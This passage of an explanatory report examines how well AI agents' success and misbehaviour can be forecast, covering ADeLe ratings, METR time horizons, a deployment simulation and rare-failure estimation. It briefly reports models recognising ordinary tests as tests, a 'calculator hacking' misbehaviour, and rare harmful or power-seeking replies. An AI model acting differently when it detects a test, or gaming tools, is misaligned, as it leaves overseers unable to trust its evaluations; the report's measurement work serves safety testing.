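| What is the cheapest valid combination of five tickets? | 2 | 5 | –2 (reasoning) | 12% |

The average forecast is 45%, which would be a poor estimate for any of these questions except perhaps the second. The margins also explain the forecasts. A better reference book might help with the visa question but not with the tickets.

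Zhou and colleagues forecast success with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They trained one for each of 15 models on the 18 ratings, the chance of guessing the answer, and the model's past results. The 16,108 questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To test how well the forecasts carry over to new material, they held back individual questions, then whole tasks, then whole benchmarks. For comparison, they trained a small language model to forecast success directly from the text of each question.

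As in the reliability study, discrimination is the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Calibration error is the average gap between forecast and actual success rates, here in percentage points. Both are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Questions held back | Discrimination: ADeLe | Discrimination: language model | Calibration error: ADeLe | Calibration error: language model |
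|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2.2 | 7.5 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 3.7 | 12.1 |

On familiar tasks, ADeLe is better calibrated than the language model but no better at telling successes from failures. Its main advantage is on unfamiliar benchmarks, though even there it ranks a failure above a success a quarter of the time. Forecasting every question from the model's average score would do so half the time.

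The decline was larger for some of the strongest models. On new benchmarks, discrimination fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think forecasts get worse on unfamiliar questions mainly because their collection of questions covers too few combinations of demands. The collection also has few very hard questions, which would matter more for the models of late 2026 because they are far stronger than o1.

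Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the published version of the study, reports that forecasts for models such as GPT-4o were about 88% accurate on new tasks. In the 2025 version, 0.88 is the discrimination score of the forecasts for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. It measures how well they separate the model's successes from its failures, not the share of forecasts that were right. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time.

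These forecasts are all for new tasks, but the tasks are written questions rather than long series of actions. To use ADeLe after a website redesign, someone would have to rate the new site's demands. In an open-ended environment, each task would have to be rated as it arrives, which is feasible because a language model does the rating.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to turn down tasks when failure would be costly. If a wrong ticket costs $400 and having a person make the booking costs $20, the agent should hand over any booking with more than a 5% chance of failure. But the calibration error averages nearly 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, which is large compared with that threshold. A booking with a forecast 3% chance of failure might really have a 7% chance.

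### The length of task an agent can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, forecasts an agent's success on a task using only the time the task takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

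METR gives each agent a set of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person time $t$ and the agent's 50% horizon is $h$, the predicted chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also gives the formula for the 80% horizon:

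$$t_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An agent with a horizon of two hours and $\beta = 1$ should complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With a flatter curve ($\beta = 0.6$), the 80% horizon would be 12 minutes.

The gap is large in real results too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. It also reports that agents were about 14 months away from doing at 80% reliability what they could already do at 50%.

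Many companies would need a success rate above 80%. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 73 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks.

Tasks with the same 50% forecast can also have very different success rates. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR examined the model's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and found that it always completed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Forecasters can't use the curve to determine which of these groups a new task belongs to.

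The shape of the curve can also distort horizon estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR replaced its failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the change only improved the model's results. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which raised the 50% horizon. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to just over two hours.

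METR tested its forecasts for new tasks by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. Giving all agents the same slope produced the smallest errors, apparently because the data are too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each agent.

Time horizons are unlikely to help much in forecasting how well an agent will do when a task's environment changes. Suppose a folder becomes read-only, as in Singh and colleagues' terminal tasks, and a person needs one extra minute to fix it. For an agent with a two-hour horizon and $\beta = 1$, lengthening a 30-minute task to 31 minutes lowers the forecast success rate from 80% to 79.5%. On one of Singh and colleagues' task sets, such changes lowered agents' scores by 31 points on average. Human time doesn't account for how much an agent relies on the thing that changed.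 The agents' original scores still predicted their ranking after the changes fairly well.

### The 2025 trend and later measurements

The March 2025 paper also made a future-agent forecast possible. It found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Continuing from there at the same rate gives the forecasts in this table. The measurements and 95% intervals for the first two models come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks:

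| Model | Forecast (hours) | Measured (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.2 | 12.0 | 5.3 to 66 |

The three forecasts are too low by factors of about 2, 2 and 4, and all of them lie below the intervals. But the starting point is also uncertain. If Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of its own interval, all three forecasts would fall inside the intervals.

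Fitting a trend to all the models since 2023 gives stronger evidence that progress sped up. On METR's larger task set, the time horizon doubled every 131 days over that period, with an interval of 107 to 161, and every 89 days for models since 2024. Some of the change comes from the test itself, since GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed the tasks and the testing software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links a similar acceleration in several other measures to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

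Forecasts that allowed for faster growth were still too low. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the measurement of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 soon convinced her that this forecast was much too conservative. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they can't show how far off she was.

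A forecast for models working without written reasoning proved too low even sooner. Using data up to April 2026, researchers had predicted time horizons of over 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Such errors are quite possible because METR had timed people on only 5 of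 its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for these systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. As a result, time horizons can keep doubling at a steady rate even when the rate at which agents are improving has changed.

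### Messier tasks

METR's tasks are cleaner than most work because each one is self-contained, has precise instructions, and usually has a result that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. In the runs examined for the 2025 paper, agents struggled most when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves. A booking agent would face both problems if a payment went through but no confirmation arrived.

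*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, which cover longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

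The trend has therefore underestimated agents' progress on tasks that a program can grade, and it is a much weaker guide to tasks that need judgment. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a company can't predict from the trend alone when an agent will be able to run its shop.

### From pre-release tests to behaviour in use

ADeLe and time horizons forecast success, while the simulation by Williams and colleagues forecasts misbehaviour. It has a new ChatGPT model continue real conversations from its predecessor. OpenAI's usual tests include "challenging prompts", which are requests that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The challenging prompts correctly predicted whether the rate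 would rise or fall in 7 of 13 cases, about as well as tossing a coin. The simulation did so in 12.

The simulation's forecasts of the rates themselves were wrong by an average factor of 1.75. With an error of that size, a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies would mean a true rate of about 6 or 18. Outsiders, who can't see OpenAI's private conversations, would do somewhat worse. The average factor was 2.44 when Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024.

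Ordinary tests are also easy for models to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from ordinary tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones. This removes one reason to distrust the simulation, though it doesn't prove that the challenging prompts predicted badly because models recognised them as tests.

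The simulation mainly forecasts behavior on new tasks, since the model stays the same while users bring new conversations. It also provides some evidence about changed environments, because the simulated environment didn't fully match the real one. This mismatch seems to have caused most of the largest errors, including the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, while changes in the conversations mattered less. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main difference was in the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software serving real users. A forecast can therefore be fairly accurate for new requests and still fail when the environment works differently.

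Agents that use many tools are harder to simulate because a tool's response can depend on files and services that have since changed, and an unreleased agent can't safely act on live systems. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 runs of a coding agent used inside OpenAI. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from the same date, past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. Another model then tried to pick the real run from pairs of one real and one simulated run. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them. Random guessing would give 50%. This realism is encouraging, but only forecasts from chats were checked against later use.

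### Estimating rare failures

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about 100 times in a billion. The chance of seeing it at least once in a simulation of a million conversations is only

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

or 9.5%. Williams and colleagues suggest looking more often where failures are likely and then correcting for it. Suppose, for example, that 1% of an agent's tasks involve deleting files, and that it deletes the wrong folder in 1 of every 10,000 of those tasks. A tester who runs 100,000 random tasks should expect 0.1 failures. Running 100,000 deletion tasks should produce about 10, and multiplying that rate by 1% gives the correct overall rate of one in a million. The method works only if the tester knows where to look. If the agent also loses data while renaming files, the estimate will be too low.

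Some requests are much more likely than others to make a language model produce a harmful reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful reply for each request in a small sample and record the highest. This maximum rises predictably as the sample grows, so they can extrapolate it to the far larger number of requests a model will receive after release.

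Here is a simplified example with invented numbers:

| Number of requests | Highest probability of a harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 million (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

The tester would have seen no harmful reply in 10,000 requests, yet would forecast that if 10 million users each sent one request after release, at least one of those requests would have a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply. Jones and colleagues report that they could forecast the emergence of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry or seeking power, for up to a thousand times as many requests as they tested.

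Small errors grow quickly over such a range. If the highest probability rose sevenfold instead of tenfold with each tenfold increase in requests, the forecast for 10 million would be 3.4% instead of 10%. The method also assumes that later requests resemble the sample. The pattern, like the ratio of near misses to crashes, may change when the agent or its environment changes.

Testers also want to see examples of a rare failure so that they can prevent it. They can generate replies until one shows the behaviour, but this takes about a million replies per example for a one-in-a-million failure. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a model to produce realistic examples with less computation, for behaviours such as swearing or switching languages. None of the earlier training methods beat the simplest approach, which is to collect real examples by generating many replies and then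 fine-tune the model on them. For the rarest failures, this approach still requires much of the computation that testers want to avoid.

### Adding a measure of risk

None of these results shows that measuring how well an agent manages risk improves a forecast based on its task success. Zhou and colleagues' ratings gave better forecasts than average accuracy did, but they describe what a question demands, not how careful the model is. METR's curve uses only task success and the time tasks take humans. Williams and colleagues forecast misbehaviour directly and compared their forecasts with the previous model's rates of misbehaviour, not with its task success.

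*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring a model's propensities, or what it tends to do, as well as its capabilities. A habit of checking before acting would be an example. Zhou and colleagues likewise encourage others to add scales for propensities and safety to ADeLe.

An evaluator could measure the incremental validity of such a scale by giving agents two batches of tasks, some with a hidden hazard. Each agent's success rate and hazard checks in the first batch would be used to forecast its losses in the second. To test the forecast in a changed environment, the second batch should use a redesigned site and different kinds of hazards. Otherwise, an agent that had only learned to check dates would appear to have learned to be careful.
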